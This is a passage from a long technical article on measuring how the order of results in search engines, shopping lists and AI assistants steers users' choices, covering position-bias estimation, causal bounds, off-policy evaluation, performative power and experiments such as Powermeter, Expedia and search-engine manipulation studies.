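second place: 1,350 / 9,000 + 300 / 1,000 = 0.45

The ratio is now 1, as it should be. The weights give A and B equal influence at both positions, as if a fair coin had decided their order.

The method also assumes that the choice of ranker does not depend on the query or the user. Agarwal, Zaitsev and Joachims (2018) call this condition "mild but crucial" in *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank*. An A/B test satisfies it by design because it assigns users to rankers at random. A change of ranker over time satisfies it only if users and their queries stay much the same. If a travel assistant changed its ranker between July and November, beach hotels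 might lose clicks because of the season as well as their new positions. The condition would also fail if a company gave the new ranker to paying subscribers first and those subscribers preferred more expensive hotels.

Even an A/B test of rankers isolates the effect of position less well than a swap does. A swap exchanges A and B and leaves everything else in place, but a new ranker that moves A from first to second may also put a much stronger hotel first and rearrange the rest of the list. The A/B test then measures the effect of changing the ranker, and researchers can attribute A's lost clicks to its new position only if they assume the position-based model. Under the cascade model, some of the loss would come from the stronger rival.

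The 2019 paper compares harvesting with deliberate swaps on two real services. On the arXiv search engine, about half of some 53,000 queries went to a swap experiment, and each of the rest went to one of three rankers chosen at random. The two methods gave similar estimates, but harvesting's were more precise because it used moves between all pairs of positions. The harvesting method, called AllPairs, estimates the single set of examination rates that best explains all these comparisons, while letting the average attractiveness of results differ for each pair of positions. In simulations, a version that used only neighbouring positions needed at least ten times as much data to be as accurate.

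The second test used 877,689 queries from Google Drive. It was harder because the two rankers gave the same top five results for 75% of queries, so those queries contributed nothing to the estimates. The estimates still came close to those from neighbour swaps, although the swaps were done at a different time and with a different ranker. This agreement shows that harvesting can replace deliberate swaps where the position-based model is adequate, but it doesn't test the model itself, since both methods assume it.

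The comparison also casts doubt on a method Wang and colleagues had proposed for estimating position bias from ordinary clicks, without swaps or several rankers. The method alternates between guessing which results users examined and predicting relevance from the results' features. In their tests, its estimates were closer to the swap estimates than a rival method's were, and it improved email search almost as much as the swap estimates did. On Google Drive, Agarwal and colleagues found its estimates far from the swap estimates, though closer than raw click rates were.

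### Position effects that differ between searches

An average position effect of 10 percentage points could mean that order changes every user's chance of choosing a hotel by 10 points, or that it changes the chance by 40 points for the quarter of users who are in a hurry and not at all for the rest. Randomization gives the correct average in both cases. Comparing positions separately for users who are in a hurry and those who aren't shows which case applies, provided both groups are large enough.

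Fang, Agarwal and Joachims (2019), in *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation*, used about 61,000 arXiv queries from a swap experiment to compare queries containing operators such as "AND" and "OR" with simpler ones. They found clearly different examination curves for the two groups. One possible reason, they suggest, is that people who write complex queries are often looking for a particular paper, and rephrase the query if the first few results don't match. People with simple queries may be exploring, so they read further down.

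Splitting the data works for two groups but not for hundreds of combinations of query, user and device. Fang and colleagues therefore extend the position-based model to let examination depend on the context x:

P(click) = e(k, x) × a

A neural network learns e(k, x) from harvested differences between rankers. Given only whether a query was simple or complex, it closely reproduced the two curves from the swap experiment. Adding the query's length and subject category improved its predictions most. In a simulation where examination depended on context, the extended model had 65% less error than a model with one curve for everybody.

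Tian and colleagues estimate the position effect directly, without splitting it into examination and attractiveness. They treat it as a heterogeneous treatment effect, which means an effect that varies with the circumstances:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is whether the user would click the result if it were first, and Y(0) is whether she would click it at position k. The formula averages the earlier difference between potential outcomes over searches with the same features x. One of their methods, a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data by features such as query length to make the groups' position effects differ as much as possible. Within each group, it then takes the difference in click rates between the first position and position k.

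This requires that, among searches with the same features, a result's position is unrelated to how likely users would be to click it in any given position. Randomly swapping results guarantees this, but with ordinary logs researchers have to assume it. The assumption fails if the assistant ranks results using something the researcher doesn't know, such as that a user sleeps badly.

Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with random swaps. With very little data, the causal forest's error was about 7% smaller than the contextual click model's, because the forest could pool similar searches. With more data, the click model was slightly more accurate. But the simulation generated its clicks from a contextual click model, which favoured that approach. Estimating the difference directly doesn't depend on the click model being right, which is an advantage when we don't know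 how an assistant's users behave.

### Removing position bias and measuring it

Researchers developed most of these methods to remove the influence of position from click data and train a better ranker on what was left. Studies of steering aim to measure that influence, so they need to estimate different quantities and can accept different errors.

Correcting clicks requires only the ratio of examination between positions. But a ratio of 0.5 fits both a list where the first position gets 30 clicks per 100 views and the second gets 15, and one where they get 0.4 and 0.2. Order changes the choices of at least 15 in every 100 users in the first list, and possibly only 1 in 500 in the second. Measuring steering therefore requires the difference in click rates, calculated over all searches. Wang and colleagues discarded searches without clicks, which suits their purpose but would leave out users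 who looked at the list and chose nothing.

Some errors that do little harm in training would distort a measure of steering. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that rankers still improved when the correction for position was too weak, but could be harmed by one that was too strong. An engineer therefore has reason to lean towards a weak correction, but the same estimate would understate how much an assistant steers its users. In their live experiment, they also smoothed noisy swap estimates by blending them with ordinary click rates at each position. Those rates partly reflect the quality of the results that usually appear there, so the blended figures no longer measure the effect of position alone.

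*Performative Power* (2022) uses the position effect as a lower bound on how much a search platform can change what its users click. Its estimate comes from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared ads in the first and second slots. They used a regression discontinuity, which limits the comparison to ads whose auction scores only just won or only just missed the higher slot. Being first rather than second increased clicks by 0.0048 per view, or about one extra click in every 208 views.

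## From a position effect to a measure of steering

Suppose an assistant offers every user hotels A and B, a coin flip decides the order, and every user books one of the two. When A comes first, 62% of users book it. When B comes first, 44% book A. The position effect is therefore 18 percentage points. The share of users who follow the order may not be 18%, and neither may the share of bookings shifted by an assistant with its own ordering policy. Calculating either share takes some algebra and a few more assumptions.

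### How many users follow the order

Let a and b be the shares of users who always book A or always book B, and let f and s be the shares who book whichever hotel comes first (first-followers) or second (second-followers). Then

a + f = 62%

a + s = 44%

Subtracting one from the other gives f − s = 18 points. The four shares also add up to 100%, which makes b equal to a minus 6 points. That leaves three equations for four unknowns, so many different populations fit the same result:

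| Population | Always A | Always B | First-followers | Second-followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest followers | 44% | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| In between | 25% | 19% | 37% | 19% |
| Most followers | 6% | 0% | 56% | 38% |

No share can be negative, so the top and bottom rows are the limits. First-followers make up between 18% and 56% of users. The share of users whose booking depends on the order is 18% in the top row and 94% in the bottom row.

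Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. If p₁ is A's share of bookings in first place and p₂ its share in second, then

max(0, p₁ − p₂) ≤ f ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₂)

These bounds are sharp, meaning they can't be narrowed using the two booking rates alone. A bigger experiment would measure the 62% and the 44% more precisely, but the range would still run from 18% to 56%.

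Tian and Pearl show that combining an experiment with ordinary usage records can tighten the bounds. A second-follower books whichever hotel the assistant lists second, so if only 26% of users book the second-listed hotel in ordinary use, at most 26% are second-followers. First-followers outnumber them by 18 points, so at most 44% of users are first-followers. This works only if the records and the experiment cover the same kind of users making the same choice.

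The range shrinks to a single point if nobody is a second-follower. Then 44% of users always book A, 38% always book B and 18% are first-followers. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, because it means that moving a hotel up the list never stops a user from booking it. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) treats it as plausible for persuasive messages, which push people in one direction. It is less certain for lists, because a user who thinks hotels can buy the top place may skip it, and someone listening to a spoken answer may remember the last hotel best.

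Separate results for different groups can reveal such people. Suppose half of users read the answer and half hear it. Among readers, A gets 66% of bookings in first place and 22% in second. Among listeners, it gets 58% in first place and 66% in second. The averages are still 62% and 44%, but the listeners' position effect is −8 points, so at least 8% of them are second-followers. The readers' effect is 44 points, so at least 44% of them are first-followers. Therefore, at least 4% of all users are second-followers and at least 22% are first-followers.

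### What the experiment reveals about one user

Suppose a user saw A first and booked it. If there are no second-followers, 44 of every 62 such users would have booked A even if it had been second, so there is a 29% chance that the order caused her booking. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from 29% to 90%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk of harm, since the exposure is then more likely than not to have caused any given case. Showing A first multiplies its bookings by only 1.4, so the experiment can't show that the order probably caused this user's booking.

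The owner of hotel A might instead ask what share of the 56% of users who wouldn't book A in second place would book it in first. If there are no second-followers, the share is 18 out of 56, or 32%. Economists call this share the persuasion rate, the subject of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018). If there may be second-followers, the rate could be anything from 32% to 100%.

Users who choose the option listed second reveal more about what they want than users who choose the first. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) treats display order as a frame, a feature of a choice that can change what people pick but not which option they prefer to end up with. If no one picks an option because it is listed second, someone who saw B first and still booked A would have booked A in either order. Adding the 44% who do this to the 38% who book B when A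 is first gives the 82% of users whose choices don't depend on the order. About 54% of that group choose A. Goldin and Reck take consistent choices as evidence of preference, but the inference fails if people make the same mistake in every frame, as they could if a flattering photo misled them in both orders.

The other 18% book whichever hotel comes first, so their bookings don't reveal which hotel they prefer. All of them might prefer A, or none, so between 44% and 62% of all users prefer A. If some users may instead book whichever hotel comes second, the range widens to between 6% and 100%.

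Researchers can't safely assume that first-followers prefer A about as often as everyone else does. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees whose choices depended more on whether enrolment was the default were also more likely to prefer being enrolled. Users who follow an assistant's order might likewise be unusual, perhaps because they hardly care which hotel they get or are in too much of a hurry to compare.

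One way to learn what people who follow the order prefer is to randomly change how carefully people choose. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. Suppose a random half of users get a reminder to compare both hotels. With the reminder, 52% book A when it is second, up from 44% without it, and 40% book B when it is second, up from 38%. The reminder has made ten more users in every hundred choose the same hotel in either order, eight of them A and two B, so 80% of the users it affected prefer A. This assumes that the reminder makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change which hotel anyone prefers. The comparison also gives no information about people who follow the order despite the reminder.

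### The effect of an ordering policy

Now suppose an assistant lists A first 90% of the time, regardless of who is asking. A's share of bookings is

0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 44% = 60.2%

Under a random order it would be 53%, so the policy has a steering effect of 7.2 points in A's favour. In general, if the policy puts A first with probability p and the reference order does so with probability r,

steering effect = (p − r) × position effect

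Here that is (0.9 − 0.5) × 18 = 7.2 points.

This formula fails when the assistant picks the order to suit the user. In the population with 18% first-followers and no second-followers, the assistant might again list A first for 90% of users and B first for the other 10%. If that 10% would all have booked B anyway, every first-follower sees A first, and A's share is 62%, which is 9 points above its share under random order. If that 10% are all first-followers, A's share is 52%, which is 1 point below its share under random order. The size and direction of the steering effect therefore depend on which users see A first, as well as how often it comes first.

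### Comparing policies with randomized logs

A researcher can use the log from one experiment with random orders to estimate what users would have chosen under other policies, by giving some entries more weight than others.

For each search i, the log records the user's request and circumstances xᵢ, the order oᵢ that she saw, and yᵢ, which is 1 if she booked A and 0 if she didn't. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) calls the policy that produced the log the logging policy, here μ, and the one under study the target policy, π. The inverse-propensity estimate of A's share under π, from n searches, is

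V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π(oᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(oᵢ | xᵢ)

The fraction is the search's weight, which is the chance that the target policy would show this user this order divided by the chance that the experiment would. Researchers set the second probability themselves, whereas the click-model correction in earlier sections divides by the chance that a user examines a result, which they have to estimate.

Suppose 1,000 searches split evenly between the two orders, with 310 bookings of A when it was first and 220 when it was second. For the policy that lists A first 90% of the time, the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so

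V̂(π) = (310 × 1.8 + 220 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 60.2%

The steering effect is this estimate minus the same estimate for the reference order.

The method is more useful when the policy depends on the user. Suppose the assistant would list A first for families and B first for business travellers. Each search in which the coin gave the order the assistant would have chosen for that user now counts twice, and the others are left out. The researcher doesn't have to know why the assistant favours an order for a given user, provided the log records the order the assistant would have shown without the coin.

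Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, applied this approach to a commercial search engine's spelling corrector. A week of random variation for a small share of users gave them about 15 million page views to reweight. They found that checking the recorded probabilities was one of the most critical steps, because dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in it. Under their method for confidence intervals, 10,000 hotel searches would give the 7.2-point steering effect a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

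The log must also include every order that the target policy or the reference order might use. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is otherwise too low. Suppose an assistant has always listed A first, and a researcher uses its log to estimate A's share under a random order. Every search gets a weight of 0.5, and the missing searches with B first count as if nobody had booked A, so the estimate is 31% instead of 53%.

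Tanaka and colleagues propose a way to use logs that show recommendations in only one order. Their weights compare how likely users are to click an item under the new policy and under the old one. The method works if what users do after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. But to calculate the weights, a researcher must already know how a new order would change clicks. So the method could extend the results of a position experiment to new policies but couldn't replace the experiment.

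Longer lists need much more data. Five hotels have 120 possible orders, so under a full shuffle each order appears in one search in 120. If the target policy always uses one order, each matching search gets a weight of 120, and a few bookings can change the estimate a lot. A simpler estimator uses one position at a time, and it needs less data because a given hotel comes first in one search in five. But it is accurate only if the other hotels don't affect how users respond to this one, and they do if the cascade model is right.

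Li and colleagues recommend making small random changes to the existing system, which is safer for users and gives precise estimates for policies similar to the existing one. This approach is less suitable for measuring steering against a fully random order, because most of the possible orders would appear rarely or never in the data.

### Performative power

The steering effect describes what an assistant's current policy does to users' choices. Performative power describes how far the assistant could change them. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, apply the idea to search engines. Let a₀ be the current arrangement of results and 𝒜 a stated set of alternatives. For each request q, let z_a(q) be the outcome under arrangement a, such as 1 if the user books hotel A and 0 if she doesn't. Then

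PP = sup over a in 𝒜 of: average over q of E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest value that any alternative can produce. The absolute value matters because changes in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. If a new arrangement moved 10% of users from A to B and another 10% from B to A, hotel A's share would stay the same, but the average in the formula would be 20 points.

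Because each request gets only one arrangement, experiments measure a simpler quantity, the *performativity gap*:

δ(a) = average of E[z_a(q)] − average of E[z_a₀(q)]

If the assistant now always lists A first and the alternative is to list B first, the gap is 44% − 62% = −18 points, which is the position effect with a minus sign. Performative power must be at least as large as this gap, ignoring the sign. For any arrangement a in the set,

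PP ≥ average of E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|

≥ |average of E[z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)]|

= |δ(a)|

The first step holds because performative power is the largest such average. The second holds because positive and negative changes can cancel when we add them before taking the absolute value. So this assistant's power over bookings of A is at least 18 points.

The true figure could be much higher. Reversing the order changes the booking of every first-follower and every second-follower, so it affects between 18% and 94% of users. Adding other actions to the set, such as rewording descriptions or leaving a hotel out, can raise the maximum but not lower it.

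Power also depends on what the assistant does now. An assistant that lists A first 90% of the time could cut A's share from 60.2% to 44% by always listing B first, so its power is at least 16.2 points. An assistant that orders hotels at random has no steering effect compared with a random order, but it could raise A's share from 53% to 62% by always listing A first, so its power is at least 9 points.

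An experiment changes the order for some users, but performative power is about changing it for all of them. *Performative Power* therefore assumes that what one user sees doesn't affect what another chooses. That assumption is reasonable for clicks on search ads but less so for hotels, which have limited rooms. If everyone saw B first, B might fill up or raise its prices, and some first-followers would end up in A.

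The figure also covers only people who use the assistant. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner extend it to a whole market by multiplying it by the share of choices that pass through the platform. If 20% of hotel bookings in Lisbon pass through the assistant, 18 points of power over its users means at least 3.6 points over the city's bookings.

Performative power limits how much a platform can gain by steering users. *Performative Power* proves that a platform with little of this power can do hardly any better than fit its predictions to how people already behave. If it has a lot, it may profit more from changing their behaviour.

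### Expressing position as a price

Hotels also compete on price, and a choice model can put position on the same scale. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) models choices by assuming that displaying, recommending or labelling an option can raise its perceived utility, which is how good it seems to the person choosing. A simple logit model for the two hotels is

log-odds of booking A = c − β × (price of A − price of B) + γ × F

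Here F is 1 if A comes first and 0 if it comes second, so γ is the boost from coming first. The constant c captures everything else about the two hotels, and β is users' sensitivity to price.

A 62% share means log-odds of about 0.49, and a 44% share means about −0.24, so γ is 0.73. To find β, the experimenter also has to vary prices at random, for example with discounts, because in ordinary data the more expensive hotels are often better. Suppose a €10 discount raises the log-odds by 0.25, which makes β 0.025 per euro. Then

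price-equivalent of first place = γ / β = 0.73 / 0.025 ≈ €29

If B were listed first, A would have to cut its price by about €29 to get 62% of bookings, the share it gets at full price when it is listed first. Researchers can do the same calculation for a language model that chooses on a user's behalf.

The €29 measures the effect on bookings, and users don't necessarily lose that amount by following the order. The figure may also not apply to any actual user. The logit model attributes the 18-point effect to a moderate pull towards first place that everyone feels, but booking rates would be the same if 18% of users always took the first hotel and the rest ignored the order. If those 18% never look at prices, no discount would get them to book the second hotel.

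Repeating the experiment with different price gaps would help distinguish these explanations. In the logit model, the position effect shrinks towards zero as one hotel becomes much cheaper than the other. If some users follow the order regardless of price, the effect never falls below their share of the population.

### Reliance and reasonable trust

Following a good ranking is often sensible, so it may seem unfair to treat it as a sign of steering. Suppose an assistant lists two hotels, the first is the better one for a user 80% of the time, and the worse one is worth €10 less to her. If she always takes the first hotel, she loses €2 on average. Comparing the hotels herself would take ten minutes, which may well be worth more than €2 to her. In an experiment that orders the hotels by coin flip, the first one is better only half the time. If she still takes it, her average loss rises to €5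 because the order no longer contains the information she was relying on, even though she is being no less sensible than before.

The objection is right that a position effect isn't evidence of a mistake. Clicks on irrelevant top results count as errors in models of trust bias, but the habit of trusting top results can still be worth having even if it sometimes leads to errors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list trust in the platform, behavioural biases and people's limited ability to process information as possible sources of the effect.

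The experiment measures reliance, meaning how far users' choices depend on the order, whether or not that is wise. How much users lose by relying on an order depends on whose interests it serves. Suppose the assistant starts ranking hotels by commission, and the first hotel is now better for the user only 40% of the time. Users had good reason to trust the old ranking, so the same people follow the order until they notice the change, which makes the new ranking profitable. During that time the position effect is still 18 points, but a follower's average loss has risen from €2 to €6.

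Competition authorities have made this kind of complaint about large platforms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite the European Union General Court's finding that Google gave its own comparison-shopping service better placement while its ranking algorithms demoted competing services. They also cite the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint accusing Amazon of steering shoppers away from offers outside the "Buy Box", the panel with the main purchase button. Neither case requires proof that users were foolish to follow the order.

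Randomized logs can also help show whether the steering harms users, which a position effect alone can't. If yᵢ in the inverse-propensity formula is the user's satisfaction with her stay, the formula estimates average satisfaction under the assistant's order and under the reference order. If satisfaction is higher under the assistant's order, its steering benefits users on average. To find out how much of the position effect comes from trust in the ranking, an experimenter could tell a random half of users that the order is random. If they believe it and still favour the first hotel, trust can't be the reason.

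Sustained shuffling could erode the trust that the experiment is meant to measure, but occasional shuffling is less likely to. If a coin flip sets the order in 1% of the answers a user gets, the first hotel is still better 79.7% of the time, and she has little reason to change her habits. Experimenters can reduce the problem by shuffling a few answers for each of many users and by keeping the changes small. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an experiment on Bing in the European Commission's case against Google had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. In their own study, a browser extension swapped only results in the top three places.

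A platform that abused its users' trust could lose it in the same way, so a short experiment may overstate how long the platform could keep steering them. How quickly users would adapt depends on whether they can recognize bad advice. Someone who books the first hotel on a list ranked by commission doesn't stay in the second, so she may not find out that it would have suited her better.

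## What position experiments have found in search and shopping lists

Researchers outside a search company can run a position experiment by rearranging results after they reach the user's browser. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this with Powermeter, an extension for Google's Chrome browser that 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024. Each time a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and showed the result, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Anyone who reloaded the page or repeated a search saw the same arrangement again. On Google there were seven arrangements:

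- the original page
- the first and second results swapped
- the first and third results swapped
- the second and third results swapped
- the shopping boxes hidden
- the shopping boxes and top ads hidden
- the shopping boxes and top ads hidden, and the first and second results swapped

On Bing, which the volunteers rarely used, the only change was to swap the first two results.

The volunteers knew the purpose of the study, so the researchers ignored each person's first four days of clicks in case people behaved differently at the start. They also removed clicks where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 of the original 56,971 clicks.

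### Clicks on Google and Bing

Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was swapped with the second result, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. (The paper's introduction gives 42%, but 44% matches the two click rates.) It lost 27 points, or 63% of its clicks, when it was swapped with the third result. The second result lost 6 points, or 39% of its clicks, when it moved to third.

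The result in first place got the most clicks on average in every arrangement. But Google's usual top result got more clicks there than the other results did when they replaced it. Its normal lead therefore comes partly from its position and partly from being the better result.

The extension sent data only when someone clicked, so these percentages leave out searches that ended without a click. If a third of searches ended that way under each order, the 19-point loss would be about 13 points across all searches.

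The study's largest figure, a 66% loss of clicks for the top result, combines the effect of adding ads and boxes with that of swapping the top two results. The researchers wanted to imitate Google's conduct in the European Commission's shopping case, where Google both added a shopping box and demoted rivals. Their extension could hide content but not add it, so they used the page without ads and boxes as the baseline. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, showing the ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 44% from that baseline. Also swapping it with the second result brought the loss to 66%. The swap therefore removed about 39% of the remaining clicks, close to its effect across all searches. Searches with a shopping box produced only 3.2% of the clicks, or about 1,500 spread over seven arrangements.

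The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, and the volunteers averaged more than 500 clicks each, so the results depend heavily on the habits of a small group. The effect may be more general, because the Commission reported a similar loss in Britain for a two-place drop in its decision. The Bing estimate of a 53% loss after one swap comes from only about 600 searches. Google has also changed its results page since the experiment, including by adding AI summaries above many results, so the same swap might have a different effect now.

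### From clicks to bookings

A 44% drop in clicks doesn't necessarily mean a 44% drop in sales. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) examined this with data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order and others in its usual order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months from November 2012, about a third of them in random order. A typical page listed around 30 hotels.

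In the random lists, hotels in the top five places were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in 21st place or lower. On average, each place down the list cut a hotel's chance of a click by 0.19 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.012 points. Each drop is about 4% of the corresponding average rate, so clicks and bookings fell by about the same proportion.

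Once someone had clicked a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and the estimated gap in that rate between the top five places and those from 21st down was 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. In Expedia's usual order, customers who clicked a hotel near the top were more likely to book it. Expedia tries to put the most suitable hotels first, so anyone relying on data from its usual order would wrongly conclude that position also influences people after they click.

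This null result covers only the effect of a hotel's position on people who had already opened its page. Hotels near the top of the list still got more bookings because more people opened their pages, so total bookings are the relevant outcome for measuring steering.

It is hard to settle whether a hotel's position affects booking after a click, because Expedia randomized the order of the hotels but not who clicked them. Someone who clicks the twentieth hotel has probably looked at more of the list than someone who clicks the first, and may be more eager to book, which would raise the booking rate per click for hotels lower in the list. If being first also made people more willing to book after clicking, the two effects could cancel out and produce the flat rate that Ursu found.

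Search ads provide some evidence that people who click lower down are more likely to buy. In a field experiment with an online retailer's ads, Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith (2011) found in *Location, Location, Location* that ads in lower positions got fewer clicks, but a larger share of those clicks led to a purchase. Suppose a shop's ad gets 43 clicks in first place, 5% of which lead to a purchase, and 24 clicks in second place, 7% of which do. Moving from first to second then reduces clicks by 44% but sales by only about 22%. However, an advertiser can randomize only its own bids, and Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) argue in *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* that rivals' bidding can still bias comparisons between positions.

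Ursu also tested why people click hotels near the top. On most pages, Expedia reserved the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places for discounted offers from unnamed hotels. Each offer pushed the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the named hotels. Customers clicked the displaced hotel less often. Ursu interprets this as evidence that people click lower hotels less because looking further down the list takes effort, rather than because they expect those hotels to be worse. But the drop could also have occurred because the offer drew attention away from the hotel below it.

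The data have two other weaknesses. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. The 7% is therefore not Expedia's true booking rate, and the results may not apply to people who looked at a random list and left without clicking. The data also contained errors, such as room prices above $19 million a night. Ursu discarded more than half of the 9.9 million hotel listings while cleaning the data.

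Ursu put position on the same scale as price using a model in which customers open hotels one at a time until it isn't worth looking further. On average, one place in the list was worth $2.64 in Ursu's dissertation and $1.92 in the published version, *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018). Earlier estimates without random variation in the ranking ran as high as $35. In the dissertation's simulations, a ranking based on what customers value left each customer about $29 better off on average, and at least 40% of that gain came from saving them effort.

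### When a higher place makes no difference

Narayanan and Kalyanam's study of Google ads found that moving up a place sometimes gained an advertiser nothing. The study compared advertisers that narrowly won a position with those that narrowly lost it. This requires the rivals' auction scores, but an advertiser normally sees only its own. According to Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, the researchers therefore used records from four retailers that had bid against one another and continued to do so for a time after the largest bought the other three.

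*Performative Power* reports that the first slot adds 0.0048 clicks per view to the second slot's average of about 0.023, an increase of 21%. But ads that moved from third to second place got no more clicks, although advertisers paid much more for second. Moving from eighth to seventh also had no effect, while moving from seventh to sixth raised clicks by 19.5% and from sixth to fifth by 16.7%.

The pattern partly reflects the layout of the page. The third ad in the right-hand column got 10.7% more clicks than the fourth, which Narayanan attributes to the third ad's place beside the first unpaid result, where people were already looking. The fifth ad was just below the point where users had to start scrolling. An option's rank can therefore be a poor guide to its visibility, which also matters for an assistant that shows products in rows of cards.

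Narayanan and Kalyanam found that position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for those the consumer had little experience with, and less when people searched for a specific brand or product. Simple comparisons of click rates made the effects look much larger, sometimes three or four times as large.

In an earlier account of the research, *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising* (2013), Kalyanam and Narayanan also examined sales. Moving from sixth place to fifth increased orders, but no other pair of neighbouring positions differed significantly. This is only weak evidence that moving up one place has no effect on orders elsewhere in the list. If one click in twenty led to an order, the first slot's extra clicks would bring one extra order in about 4,200 views, which would be easy to miss even in a large dataset. The 2013 account also concludes that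 simple comparisons understate the effect of position on clicks, the opposite of the published paper's conclusion, so its other estimates may not have been final either.

### A short list of similar hotels

Moving up a list can even be a disadvantage. In an experiment in Israel, 858 adults used a mock booking site to choose a hotel in Tel Aviv for a weekend. The site listed ten real four-star hotels with similar prices and review scores. Across ten versions of the list, each hotel appeared once in every position. If order had no effect, each position would get about 10% of the choices.

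The first three positions got about 13% each, while the fifth and sixth got 6% and 6.6%. Hotels at the bottom did better than those in the middle, so a hotel in sixth place would have gained from moving down to tenth. When asked what had influenced them, participants mentioned photos, prices and reviews, but nobody mentioned the order.

The experiment also supports Ursu's view that position affects choices mainly by changing which options people inspect. Participants opened the pages of 3.6 hotels on average, and these hotels also came more often from the top and bottom of the list than from the middle. Participants chose 21% of the hotels they opened and 3.5% of those they didn't. But they weren't booking with their own money, and they may have opened some hotels because they already liked them.

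The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated that 58% of participants leaned towards the top of the list and 42% towards the bottom. But the model assumed that these leanings follow a bell curve, and the fitted curve was so wide that it had to put many people on each side of zero. The results therefore don't show how many people prefer the bottom. The advantage of the last few hotels does cast doubt on monotonicity, the assumption that moving an option up never makes anyone less likely to choose it.

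### Rankings and voting preferences

The order of search results can also affect what people believe, because it affects what they read. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson report five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Some participants saw search results that ranked pages favouring one candidate highest. These rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups.

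Epstein's research group has since reported several replications, including a British one in *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016). *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, cites one of the original experiments, in which the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted further than the rest. Those who noticed may have read more of the pages, so this doesn't show that noticing bias makes people easier to persuade.

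*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* argues that search rankings influence people because they have learned to trust the top result. Most searches, it says, are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. People then bring the same trust to questions without a single right answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. If so, an assistant that is reliable on facts could also gain influence over purchases. But the voting experiments can't separate this trust from the effect of reading the highest-ranked pages first.

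Those experiments put pages supporting one candidate at the top, which changed the arguments voters read, whereas moving a hotel up a list leaves its price and rooms the same. The shift in preferences therefore combines the effect of the order with the persuasiveness of the pages. A voter who changes her mind after reading a good argument is still responding to the order, but less directly than someone who takes the first hotel because it is first.

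The group's claims about real elections are much less secure. *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'* (Addady, 2015) reported on one of them. The researchers later wrote in an article for ProMarket that Google had likely been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments show how a biased ranking could affect undecided people who use it, but not that Google's rankings favoured a candidate or that the shift would last through months of news, advertising and conversations with friends. The effect on a whole electorate also depends on how many people the ranking could reach. If 10% of voters are undecided, 80% of them see the biased results, and the ranking changes the choice of 20% of those, it would move 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6% of all voters, which matters only in a close election.

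### Why the effects differ

The same move, from first place to second, had very different effects in these experiments:

| List | Rate in first place | Rate in second place | Relative loss | What the rates measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing results | about 49% | about 23% | 53% | Share of clicks |
| Google results | 43% | 24% | 44% | Share of clicks |
| Google ads | about 2.8% | 2.3% | 17% | Clicks per view |
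| Ten similar hotels | 12.8% | 13.1% | none | Share of final choices |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the Google and Bing rows track whichever result normally came first, while the hotel row averages over all ten hotels. The hotel comparison, with 858 people, also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a modest loss is possible.

These differences probably depend partly on how similar the options seem to the user. A user with a strong favourite will look for it anywhere on the page, but someone who sees little difference may as well take the first. This fits the finding that well-known advertisers gained little from a higher slot. In the Powermeter data, the top result lost a larger share of its clicks when Google had found more pages for the search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the best results for such searches are more alike, though they didn't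 vary similarity experimentally.

Closeness can't be the only reason, because the ten hotels were deliberately similar and second place still did as well as first. The hotels also took little effort to inspect, since all ten were on one page that needed very little scrolling, with a photo, price and review score for each. On Google, the top result lost more from the swap when other material, such as specialized search results, separated it from the second. Pan, Zhang and Law (2013), in *The Complex Matter of Online Hotel Choice*, also found that the number of hotels and the presence of images affect which ones people look at. Three hotels recommended by an assistant take less reading than Expedia's list of 30, so Expedia's loss of 4% per place can't simply be applied to them.

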